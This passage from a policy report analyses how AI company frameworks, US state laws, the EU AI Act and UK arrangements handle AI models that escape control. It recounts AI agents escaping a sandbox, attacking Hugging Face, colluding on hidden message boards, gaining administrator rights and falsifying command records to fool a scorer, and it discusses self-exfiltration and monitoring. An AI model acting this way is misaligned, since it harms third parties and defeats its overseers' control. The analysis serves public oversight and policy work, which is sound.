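Publishing a rule at least lets outsiders notice when a company breaks or changes it. In 2024, Anthropic reported that it had completed a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline in its own policy. Without the published rule, outsiders would probably never have heard of such a small lapse. Anthropic then extended the deadline to six months, saying that the shorter one led to rushed work. The extension may well have been sensible, but Anthropic made that decision itself after missing the original deadline.

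OpenAI's August pauses are better evidence that a framework can affect a company's behaviour. The company accepted delays and a large computing bill, and it had already publicly committed to treating a Critical model differently. However, the slowdown followed an embarrassing attack on another company, so it is hard to tell how much the framework contributed.

The attack also showed that stricter wording would not be enough, because the promise in a framework takes effect only when the company recognises that a model is dangerous. OpenAI had underestimated the model that led the attack.

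Nobody outside the companies can stop them from loosening their rules. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company must publish each new version by the day it takes effect, but need not give advance notice. It has issued nine versions since 2023, five of them in 2026. Some changes have added oversight, such as the trust's power to request outside reviews, while others have reduced it. For example, version 3.4 limits the completely unredacted Risk Reports to a group of at least 200 employees, whereas all regular staff received them before. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders can reject its advice, subject to oversight by a board committee.

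Both companies also make exceptions for competition. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and remains more protective than the rival. Anthropic's exception is broader. It used to promise adequate safeguards whatever other companies did. Since February 2026, it has separated its own plans from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it says it cannot commit to carrying out the industry-wide measures on its own. It still promises to delay a model that could largely automate AI research if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all its relevant competitors have strong safeguards and Anthropic does not. In other cases it may pause but does not have to.

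Anthropic argues that if careful companies stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". This is a serious argument, but every company can make it, and if they all do, nobody stops. Anthropic also concedes that the situation it describes had not arisen when it changed the rule. OpenAI's two-week pause shows that a leading company can manage a short pause on its own, though a six-month pause would be a much harder test.

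The companies now say they need common rules. On 30 November, OpenAI proposed a starting point for shared safety standards in *People must remain in control of the future*. Anthropic's policy says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough.

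## Does US law cover an AI system that escapes?

No federal statute deals directly with AI systems that escape. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI applied federal reporting requirements to models that posed certain dangers, including evasion of human control, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that require the largest AI developers to plan for a model that evades control. But a developer whose model escaped might not have to tell any of the three states, because most of the reporting rules apply only after someone dies or gets hurt.

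An older federal law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to break into computers intentionally, but it is hard to apply to an AI system that escapes. In KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute said that a foreign state would probably have violated the act if it had deliberately done what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face. But nobody at OpenAI is known to have wanted the agents to attack another company, and prosecutors can't charge an AI model.

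### One definition in three states

California's Senate Bill 1047 was the forerunner of the state laws. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, it would have required leading AI companies to keep a kill switch and undergo yearly outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that a law focused on the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security".

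A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul proposed rewriting New York's RAISE Act in nearly the exact words of SB 53, and that legislators then negotiated some stronger provisions back in. Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025, and LegiPlex's *New York 2025-2026 Regular Session* dates the agreed amendments to 27 March 2026. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

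All three laws apply to "frontier developers", meaning those that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They place heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. Most of the duties depend on a shared term, "catastrophic risk". *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, calls the Illinois definition "virtually identical" to the other two.

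The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading "the control of its frontier developer or user".

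A model that evades control is therefore a catastrophic risk only if it could plausibly cause harm on that scale. A self-replicating model that nobody could eradicate would probably not qualify if it did little except use other people's computers.

The words "single incident" could also matter for a population of copies. METR's imagined rogue agents would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year from many separate frauds, none of them anywhere near $1 billion. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis from July of that year, the bill then covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", which would have suited such a case better. Under the enacted wording, a lawyer could still argue that the escape itself was the single incident and that all the frauds arose from it. (The same revision made another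 part of the definition stricter on developers, by lowering the number of deaths or injuries from more than 100 to more than 50.)

### Duties before anything goes wrong

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a frontier safety framework and comply with it. Companies once made such promises voluntarily, but a large developer that breaks them can now be fined. The developer still writes the framework, and can weaken it as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

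The table compares the main provisions, based on the California text, New York's *S. 8828* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Takes effect 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties start a year later |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after determining, or having reason to believe, that it occurred | 72 hours after having reason to believe that it occurred |
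| Deadline if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on another schedule the state agrees to | Every three months, or on another schedule the state agrees to |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
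| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The duties covering internal use are the most relevant to escape, because developers usually run their strongest models inside the company first. A framework must explain how the developer protects unreleased model weights and how it manages "risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". It must also explain how the developer reviews its safeguards before using a model extensively internally.

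The laws require much less disclosure about these models than about released ones. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model, which means making it available to third parties other than outside testers. OpenAI never had to publish such a report for the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. For internal use, the state receives only a confidential summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk. According to a CalMatters transcript, Wiener told fellow legislators that an earlier version of SB 53 would have made these assessments public.

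Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that if reporting duties depend on risk assessments and there are no minimum standards for those assessments, companies benefit from skipping them or doing them badly. A company that assessed nothing, for example, would have nothing to summarise. The duty to follow a published framework limits this somewhat, since a large developer could be fined for not assessing internal use if it had promised to, though the developer decides how demanding that promise is.

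The fines are small for large developers. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that only just qualifies as large. Smaller frontier developers also have to report critical safety incidents, but the civil penalties apply only to large ones. In each state, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties.

None of the three laws requires a developer to compensate others for harm its model causes. At a California Assembly hearing on 10 August, Kyla Guru of Anthropic said that when software acts on its own inside real networks, "someone has to be watching it and be accountable for it", according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). The state laws hold developers accountable for their frameworks, reports and public statements. A company harmed by an escaped model would have to rely on other law, which all three acts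 leave in place.

### What developers have to report

The three laws define a "critical safety incident" in the same way. It is any of the following:

- **Access to weights:** Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration, leads to death or bodily injury.
- **Catastrophic harm:** A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- **Loss of control:** Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
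- **Deception:** A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

The laws do not define "loss of control". The injury requirement makes this less of a problem, because a developer does not have to decide whether every misbehaving chatbot counts. But if no one is injured, a developer could lose control of a model completely and not have to report it as loss of control.

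A model that copied its weights to rented servers and kept running there without hurting anyone would have fully escaped. The developer would not have to report this under the weights or loss-of-control categories, which require death or injury, or as catastrophic harm, because none occurred. The developer would have to report it only if the model had deceived the developer in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. A model might not need to deceive anyone if it could leave through a connection somebody had forgotten to close.

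The 24-hour deadline doesn't fill this gap, because it applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents. The developer could report the escape voluntarily. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the states don't have to review those reports.

### The Hugging Face attack under the definition

Arnold and Llerena applied this definition to the Hugging Face attack within days of OpenAI's admission in July. They concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report the attack. They assumed that the models involved were large enough to count as frontier models.

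Arnold and Llerena rule out three of the four categories because they require actual harm. Nobody is known to have died or been injured, which excludes the weights and loss-of-control categories. The catastrophic-harm category comes closer to applying, because the definition of catastrophic risk includes an autonomous cyberattack, but the known damage was far below $1 billion. The fourth category, deception, has three conditions.

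**Deceptive techniques against the developer.** In July, Arnold and Llerena thought that the agents might have met the condition of deceiving the developer, because they had bypassed restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen information. But the agents might also have been using every available means to solve the task, and public accounts did not say whether they had tried to hide what they did.

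The reports published in August answer much of this. The outside investigators found that agents had falsified records of their commands, apparently to deceive an automatic scorer. If a check against cheating is one of a developer's "controls", the agents were trying to subvert one. However, OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent had got its answer, so the agents were trying to fool a control that did not exist. The investigators also found only rare and weak attempts to deceive people.

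The first complication probably doesn't prevent this condition from being met, because the law requires deceptive techniques used "to subvert" controls but doesn't expressly require them to succeed. The second depends on whether deceiving a developer's software counts as deceiving the developer. It probably should, since AI companies leave much of their monitoring to software. The agents' message boards are weaker evidence. They got around OpenAI's attempt to keep the agents apart, but getting around a barrier isn't necessarily deceptive. The case that this condition is met is much stronger than it was in July.

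The law excludes deception aimed at the developer's controls when it occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior". ExploitGym, the test the agents were taking, was designed to elicit hacking. Arnold and Llerena argue that it was not designed to elicit deception of OpenAI, let alone an attack on a real company, so the exception arguably does not apply. KQED read the exception more broadly, writing that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The text does not support this, because the exception covers only tests designed to elicit that deception. Under KQED's reading, a company could avoid reporting almost anything by running it as a test.

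According to OpenAI's later account, the first message board began in May with an ordinary training task, so part of the conduct happened outside ExploitGym. This makes the broad reading even less helpful to the company. The false records in the investigators' report, however, date from the test period.

Arnold and Llerena considered a material increase in catastrophic risk the hardest condition to satisfy. Better hacking ability makes an AI system more dangerous, but so do most improvements in AI. Because the attack caused no injuries and little financial loss, they thought it was too far removed from a disaster that could kill dozens of people.

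The August reports make the danger look greater. Hundreds of agents worked together without OpenAI's leaders understanding it, and agents gained administrator rights on the company's research network. The definition of catastrophic risk includes autonomous cyberattacks, which these agents carried out, and evasion of the developer's control, which they did at least to some extent.

But the legal test is whether the model used deception in a way that demonstrates the increased risk, not whether the incident as a whole was alarming. The false entries that investigators found were all small, obvious trials. The agents were dangerous mainly because they could find unknown flaws and work together, and OpenAI's staff failed to stop them partly because they misread the warnings. A regulator could reasonably decide that the deception itself showed little about the risk of mass deaths, or could reasonably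 decide the opposite because agents that try to falsify records may do it better next time.

California's emergency office, which receives the reports, read the law more narrowly. At the hearing on 10 August, its deputy director for homeland security, Jonathan Snow, said that the attack "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to require reports of every security breach at an AI company. Snow spoke before the outside investigators published their findings on the falsified records. The office's conclusion is still defensible, but only because of the law's condition about catastrophic risk.

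Another weakness of the rule is that its deadline can pass before the best evidence of deception is published. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July. If it discovered a reportable incident that day, the 15 days ended on 4 August, but the investigators did not publish that evidence until later in the month. In New York and Illinois, the 72-hour deadline will start once a developer has reason to believe that a critical safety incident has occurred. This does not require certainty, but the developer still has to recognise deception and estimate its effect on catastrophic risk before then.

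The year's other break-ins fit the definition even less well. The Claude and Gemini models that entered real companies' systems during Irregular's tests used a connection that people had left open, and there is little sign that they deceived their developers. In the UK AISI's test, Claude Mythos 5 deceived the maintainer of a software project, but the state laws count deception only if a model uses it against its own developer.

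### Why the bar is so high

Legislators raised the reporting threshold in the last weeks before SB 53 passed. The July 2025 version would have required developers to report any unauthorised access to a model's weights, even if no one was hurt. They would also have had to report loss of control that caused financial or property damage, and a model's deception of its developer, whether or not it was shown to increase catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face attack would probably have been reportable under that version, either as deception or as loss of control that cost another company money.

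According to a September analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. They limited some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm" and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits. Illinois has since adopted one, and the law firm Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law as the first in the country to mandate such audits of large AI developers.

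The changes were partly political, since Newsom had already vetoed a stronger bill. Wiener told KQED that the aim was a law that was meaningful "and that he would sign". Legislators also wanted to protect trade secrets and security, and to avoid burdening companies that were not at the frontier. A more general reason was uncertainty. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice of when to regulate as an "evidence dilemma": rules that come too early may lock in bad policy, but waiting for evidence may leave society exposed. SB 53 was supposed to ease the dilemma by having companies disclose more about the risks.

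There is also a practical argument for a high reporting threshold. AI agents cheat and mislead people so often that a duty to report every case could overwhelm officials with trivial reports. METR found deception in more than half of the incidents it analysed at four companies. Not all of these would have qualified under the July wording, but a cautious company might have reported many of them anyway.

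Arnold and Llerena's main objection is that the high bar defeats the purpose of reporting. If an AI system kills dozens of people, the state will probably find out even without a report from the developer. A report is most useful when it tells outsiders something new before anyone gets hurt. Yet a developer must first establish that a model was deceptive and that catastrophic risk has increased, which may itself require an investigation. The Illinois bill's sponsor said its purpose was to put safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs", according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen advances critical AI safety measure to address catastrophic risks*, but three of the four reporting categories apply only afterwards.

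Arnold and Llerena would extend reporting to events that are unexpected, show advanced abilities in areas such as hacking, or expose security failures. They would give companies more time to report less urgent events and keep sensitive details confidential. These measures would reduce the burden, though "unexpected" is a vague standard for a technology its developers can't fully predict.

The worry about trivial reports applies much less to stolen or escaped weights. Once developers discover a copy, they can usually tell whether the weights left their systems without permission, and such events should be rare. Requiring a short report even when nobody has been injured would add little work, and the report could warn a state while there are still few copies to remove. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 included this rule, but the drafters took it out. The bill's whistleblower provisions keep a somewhat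 broader definition that also counts property damage from stolen weights, but it only helps determine which employees the law protects.

With a lower reporting threshold, the state might still not learn much. California's reporting form requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" and whether the incident involved internal use. It does not require details of how the sandbox worked, how long detection took or whether there had been earlier warnings, all of which Arnold and Llerena consider essential. The reports are exempt from public records requests. OpenAI's voluntary reports on Hugging Face contained far more than SB 53 would have required.

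But under voluntary disclosure, companies choose what to reveal. Outsiders were the first to bring up the RubyGems attack and Gemini's break-ins. Mission Local also mentions that OpenAI had not disclosed an attack on a German website. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the Hugging Face attack. SB 53 would allow him to seek a fine if OpenAI had broken its own framework, even without a reportable incident. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

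Newsom's office told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs", but the law's annual review does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, which only the legislature can change. In that review, which must start by 1 January 2027, the state's technology department must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer.

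New York has more flexibility. New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* describes a new office, funded by fees on developers, that can issue rules and enforce the act. The office may consider requiring additional information that would "facilitate safety and transparency", including more detail after a critical safety incident. From January 2027, it could try to use this power to make developers disclose escapes and break-ins that fall outside the statutory definition, though it cannot change the definition itself.

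## What does the EU AI Act require?

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable AI models to assess and reduce the risk of losing control of them, and its preamble mentions self-replication. Its fines can be far larger than those under the American state laws. But the Act mainly regulates models on the EU market, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers a model that escapes during testing, before release.

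### Models with systemic risk

*Article 3* of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform many different tasks. Some of these models pose a "systemic risk", which must meet three conditions. The risk must be specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread widely through the businesses and products that build on the model.

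The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. In the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice said they expected the code's safety rules to cover about 5 to 15 companies.

*Recital 110* of the Act gives examples of systemic risks that international work has identified, including "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and the risk of models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models". A recital explains the purpose of a law and helps courts interpret it, but creates no duties of its own.

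The duties are in Article 55, which applies to "providers", roughly the companies that develop these models and put them on the market. In the Future of Life Institute's copy of *Article 55*, there are four:

- **Evaluation:** Providers must test their models by state-of-the-art methods, which includes deliberately trying to make them misbehave.
- **Risk mitigation:** They must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level that may come from a model's development, release or use.
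- **Incident reporting:** They must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, "without undue delay".
- **Cybersecurity:** They must adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure.

### The Code of Practice and its signatories

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's code specifies three things that Article 55 leaves open: which risks to test for, how much security is enough, and how many days "undue delay" is. Independent experts wrote it, and the Commission published it in July 2025 and later confirmed it as an adequate way to show compliance.

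Signing the code is voluntary. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 organisations that have signed all of it, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta has not signed, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Alibaba and Z.ai, whose open-weight models did well in replication tests, are not on the list either.

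Article 55 binds companies whether or not they sign the code of practice. Signatories can point to the code to show that they comply, while other providers have to show the Commission that their own methods are adequate. Under the code's own terms, however, following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. A signatory that broke the code would lose its easiest defence, but the Commission could fine it only for breaching the Act.

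### Loss of control as a mandatory subject

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires signatories to look for systemic risks of any kind and to always assess four. One is loss of control, which the code defines as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The others are weapons of mass destruction, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

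The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage, so unlike California's "catastrophic risk", it would cover a self-replicating model that did little harm if people could no longer shut it down. A signatory could still argue that the risk was not *systemic*, because in cases of doubt the code follows the Act's definition, which requires a significant impact on the EU market. A model running on hundreds of thousands of European computers might meet that condition through its reach alone.

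The code also lists possible sources of risk, and the lists largely match the first three conditions for an escape: capability, propensity and opportunity. The 14 capabilities include being able to operate autonomously, evade human oversight, and "self-replicate, self-improve, or modify its own implementation environment". The ten propensities include misalignment, power-seeking, harmful resistance to changes to their goals, and "colluding" with other AI systems, which OpenAI's agents did on their message boards a year after the code came out. The third list covers circumstances such as access to tools and computing power, weak security and limited human oversight.

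Signatories must take these sources into account, but the code does not require a separate test for each. They must develop scenarios for loss of control, evaluate the model, estimate how likely and severe the harm would be, and define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. If the risk is unacceptable after adding a safety margin, the company may not proceed with the model's development, release or use until it has reduced the risk.

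This is stricter in one respect than the companies' own frameworks. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI treats self-replication alone as a reason to strengthen safeguards, but as signatories both need tiers for loss of control. OpenAI's "exploratory" tiers are presumably how it meets this requirement. The companies still choose where to set the tiers, and a company that set them high enough would rarely have to act.

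By the time a model goes on the market, the signatory must give the AI Office a report explaining its reasoning about the model's risks. The report must be unredacted unless national security law requires redactions. Qualified outsiders must normally have evaluated the model too, though a company can go ahead without them if it searched early and found nobody suitable.

### Protecting the weights from the model

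The code's definition of "insider threats" includes hostile operations by AI models as well as by disgruntled employees and industrial spies. One example it gives is self-exfiltration, in which a model steals its own weights.

Signatories must keep a register of every device and location where the weights of an unreleased model are stored. They must restrict access to those devices and set up an alert for when anyone copies the weights to a device the signatory does not manage. They must also encrypt stored weights, limit how many people have access, and use sandboxes to make self-exfiltration less likely. A signatory may replace any of these measures with another that achieves the same objective. The security rules do not apply to a model that is less capable than one anybody can already download.

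The code sets a fairly concrete standard for security against outside attackers who do not work for a state. Security must hold against the equivalent of about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. The code sets no comparable standard for how capable a model a sandbox must be able to contain, an omission that looks more serious after the breakout at OpenAI.

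### Reporting deadlines

Signatories must send the AI Office a first report within a fixed number of days after learning that their model was involved in an incident. The deadline also applies if they aren't certain that the model caused the incident but consider it reasonably likely.

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
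| A serious cybersecurity breach, including self-exfiltration or theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The company then has to send updates at least every four weeks until the case is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. The first report must describe the chain of events and the harm. The final one must analyze the causes, including any safeguards that failed. California requires only a "short and plain statement". Arnold and Llerena point out that the Act lets the EU share such information with countries that sign confidentiality agreements, so some of it could reach American officials.

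Read alone, the five-day rule would require a developer to report a model that copied out its own weights even if nobody got hurt, which would close the largest gap in the American laws. But the code provides that the Act's definitions prevail over its own wording, and the Act defines "serious incident" more narrowly.

Under Article 3, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The code's other three deadlines cover exactly these results, and the code adds only cybersecurity breaches.

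The text therefore better supports a strict reading, in which the five-day deadline applies only when a breach also causes one of the listed harms. One could argue for a broader reading because signatories promised to report serious breaches in their own right, and the Commission endorsed the code with that promise in it. If the strict reading is right, a developer might not have to report a harmless escape in Europe either. The European definition is still broader than the American ones, because it includes breaches of fundamental rights and serious property damage without a $1 billion minimum.

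An escape that caused none of these harms could still count as a "near miss", meaning that a serious incident could have happened but did not. If a near miss seriously undermines a company's case that a released model is safe enough, the company must update its report on that model and send the new version to the AI Office. This applies even if the near miss involved a different but similar model. The AI Office could therefore learn of an unreleased model's escape through the report on a released one, though the code allows a "reasonable amount of time" for the update.

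### Does a breakout during internal testing count?

Suppose an agent escapes during an internal test and damages another company's systems, and its developer has never released the underlying model. The first question is whether Article 55 applies to the model at all, which comes before the question of how serious the damage was.

On the narrow reading, the Act does not cover unreleased models. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they are placed on the market. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, cites this exclusion and a similar one in Article 2(8), and concludes that the Act regulates only models placed on the EU market. Testing an unreleased model's hacking skills is clearly development. If the exclusion applies, the developer does not have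 to report anything under Article 55, whatever the agent did during the test.

The broad reading starts from the purpose of the duties. Article 55 requires providers to assess risks from a model's development as well as its release and use. Recital 110 describes systemic risks as arising "along the entire lifecycle of the model", and signatories to the code promise to report serious incidents over that same lifecycle, which the code treats as including development before release. It would be odd to require companies to assess the risk of an escape during development but not to report one that happens then.

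Some internal use also counts as placing a model on the market. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), this happens when a provider builds a model into its own AI system and puts that system into service. Models used for purely internal processes are excepted, unless they pose systemic risk. However, the Act defines putting a system into service for one's own use as use "in the Union for its intended purpose", and a test that goes wrong on American computers is hard to fit within that definition.

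For a model that its developer has only tested, the narrow reading is stronger, because an explicit exclusion normally outweighs an argument from purpose. The broad reading becomes stronger once the developer relies on the unreleased model for everyday work. A model that has been writing the code for a company's products for months, for example, is no longer just a research subject. The European Commission's *General FAQ* extends the duties to models used in internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others.

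The Hugging Face attack is an easier case than the hypothetical one. Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which was already on sale, so the research exclusion may not cover the whole incident. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI had to report the attack, but that future incidents may fall outside the Act. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) is less certain that the duty applied.

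It is also unclear whether the harm would qualify. Stealing private data might breach fundamental rights if the data included personal information about Europeans, but it is unclear whether a break-in of this kind is "serious harm to property". The European Commission's (2025) draft guidelines on serious incidents cover a separate duty for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, and do not address Article 55. The Commission published a reporting template for Article 55 in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*, but companies have little guidance on when they must use it.

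OpenAI has so far made that judgement itself. Hennis's title indicates that it reported the Hugging Face incident. *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Euractiv article, cites a Commission spokesperson as saying that the company did not report its agents' attack on RubyGems. The AI Office knew of that attack and was in contact with OpenAI. The article adds that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it.

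### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, seek access to a model to evaluate it, require a company to reduce risks, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as Help Net Security reports in *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

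The 2026 Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act, did not change these powers. It postponed the main requirements for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026) confirms that it did not affect the August start of enforcement.

The AI Office plans to talk to companies before it considers fines. The European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" as its first tool of choice and reserves its formal powers for cases where these are not enough. In late July, an association of small European technology companies complained to Soares that Europe had been silent about the Hugging Face attack.

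By October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, had announced in Dublin that the AI Office had sent requests for information about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the news. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report, the AI Office sent the requests to OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident and to Anthropic over its models' break-ins at three organisations, after judging the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

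A request for information is not a finding that a company broke the law, and legal experts dispute whether the Act applies to these incidents. The companies may also have an argument against fines, because the break-ins happened before 2 August. The duties were already in force then, but the Commission could not yet enforce them. Still, the requests suggest that the AI Office considers internal testing its concern, and they may produce information that no reporting rule would have.

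The office will need staff to review the answers. Soares reports that it had 145 staff in July, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that had urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that with so few staff, the office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models.

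## How do the UK, China and international agreements treat the risk?

The UK has no statute on the most capable AI models, and China's binding rules mostly concern AI services offered to the public. But officials in both countries have named loss of control as a risk. Governments have also jointly acknowledged this risk since 2023, although they have not agreed on an enforceable limit on self-replication.

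### The UK: a research institute and no statute

In October 2025, Sir Ken McCallum, head of the UK's domestic security service, MI5, warned of "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control". According to a House of Lords Library briefing, he called this a potential future risk and said he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios". In a speech a year later, he announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre. *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (Khanna, 2026) reports that the speech dealt with terrorists' use of AI and threats from hostile states.

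The first warning led to a debate in the House of Lords on 8 January 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Lord Fairfax of Cameron, who had help from the campaign group ControlAI, asked the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in the UK and seek an international ban. Baroness Bennett was sceptical that language models would ever reach human-level intelligence, and worried more about public services that stop working when power or data connections fail. Baroness Kidron described something closer to passive loss of control than to an escape. She said people would lose control because they had designed systems "in which no one is responsible", and because the country depended on a few foreign suppliers.

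Lord Leong, replying for the government, agreed that AI had to stay within human control but promised no new law. He said regulators should deal with most AI "at the point of use", under existing rules such as data protection and equality law. Lord Clement-Jones asked whether this let the developers of general-purpose AI avoid regulation. Leong answered that the government was still working out what level to regulate at.

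The level at which AI is regulated matters a great deal for an escape. Regulation at the point of use works when a hospital or a bank runs an AI system and answers to a regulator for it. But there is no such user when a model escapes during a developer's test, and copies on hijacked machines have no legitimate operator. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes hacking a crime, but like its American counterpart, it targets people who intend to hack.

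The government relies instead on the AI Security Institute (AISI), which built RepliBench. One AISI team designs ways to stop AI systems from undermining human control, for example by having people check actions that an automated monitor flags as suspicious. Another team funds research into making systems follow human intentions. The institute had tested more than 30 frontier models by January. In June, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister told the Lords that it was one of only a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release.

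Companies give AISI this access voluntarily. *Guardrails for growth*, published by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, points out that AISI "is not a regulator". Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see new models before release or hear about incidents, or that a company will act if AISI considers a model less safe than the company does.

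The governing Labour Party's 2024 manifesto went further, promising binding regulation of "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Ministers then put off the bill. By December 2025, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, was considering "specific areas" instead of one big law. The minister for AI, Narayan (2026), wrote in a letter of 23 September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Five days later, the Foreign Office repeated the point-of-use approach in a written answer, which appears in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

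The Commons committee lists ten gaps in the UK's arrangements. Several bear directly on escape: there are too few controls on internal use and containment, developers have no duty to report incidents, and the government has no power to halt a deployment. But the committee notes that companies in the US and China develop most of the leading models, outside British jurisdiction. A British power to halt deployment could keep a model off the British market, but it would not stop a company from testing that model in California.

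The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is before Parliament, would help a little. It would require serious cyberattacks on essential services to be reported within 24 hours and bring data centres under the rules. The government might then hear about an escaped model from its victims, even if the developer didn't report it.

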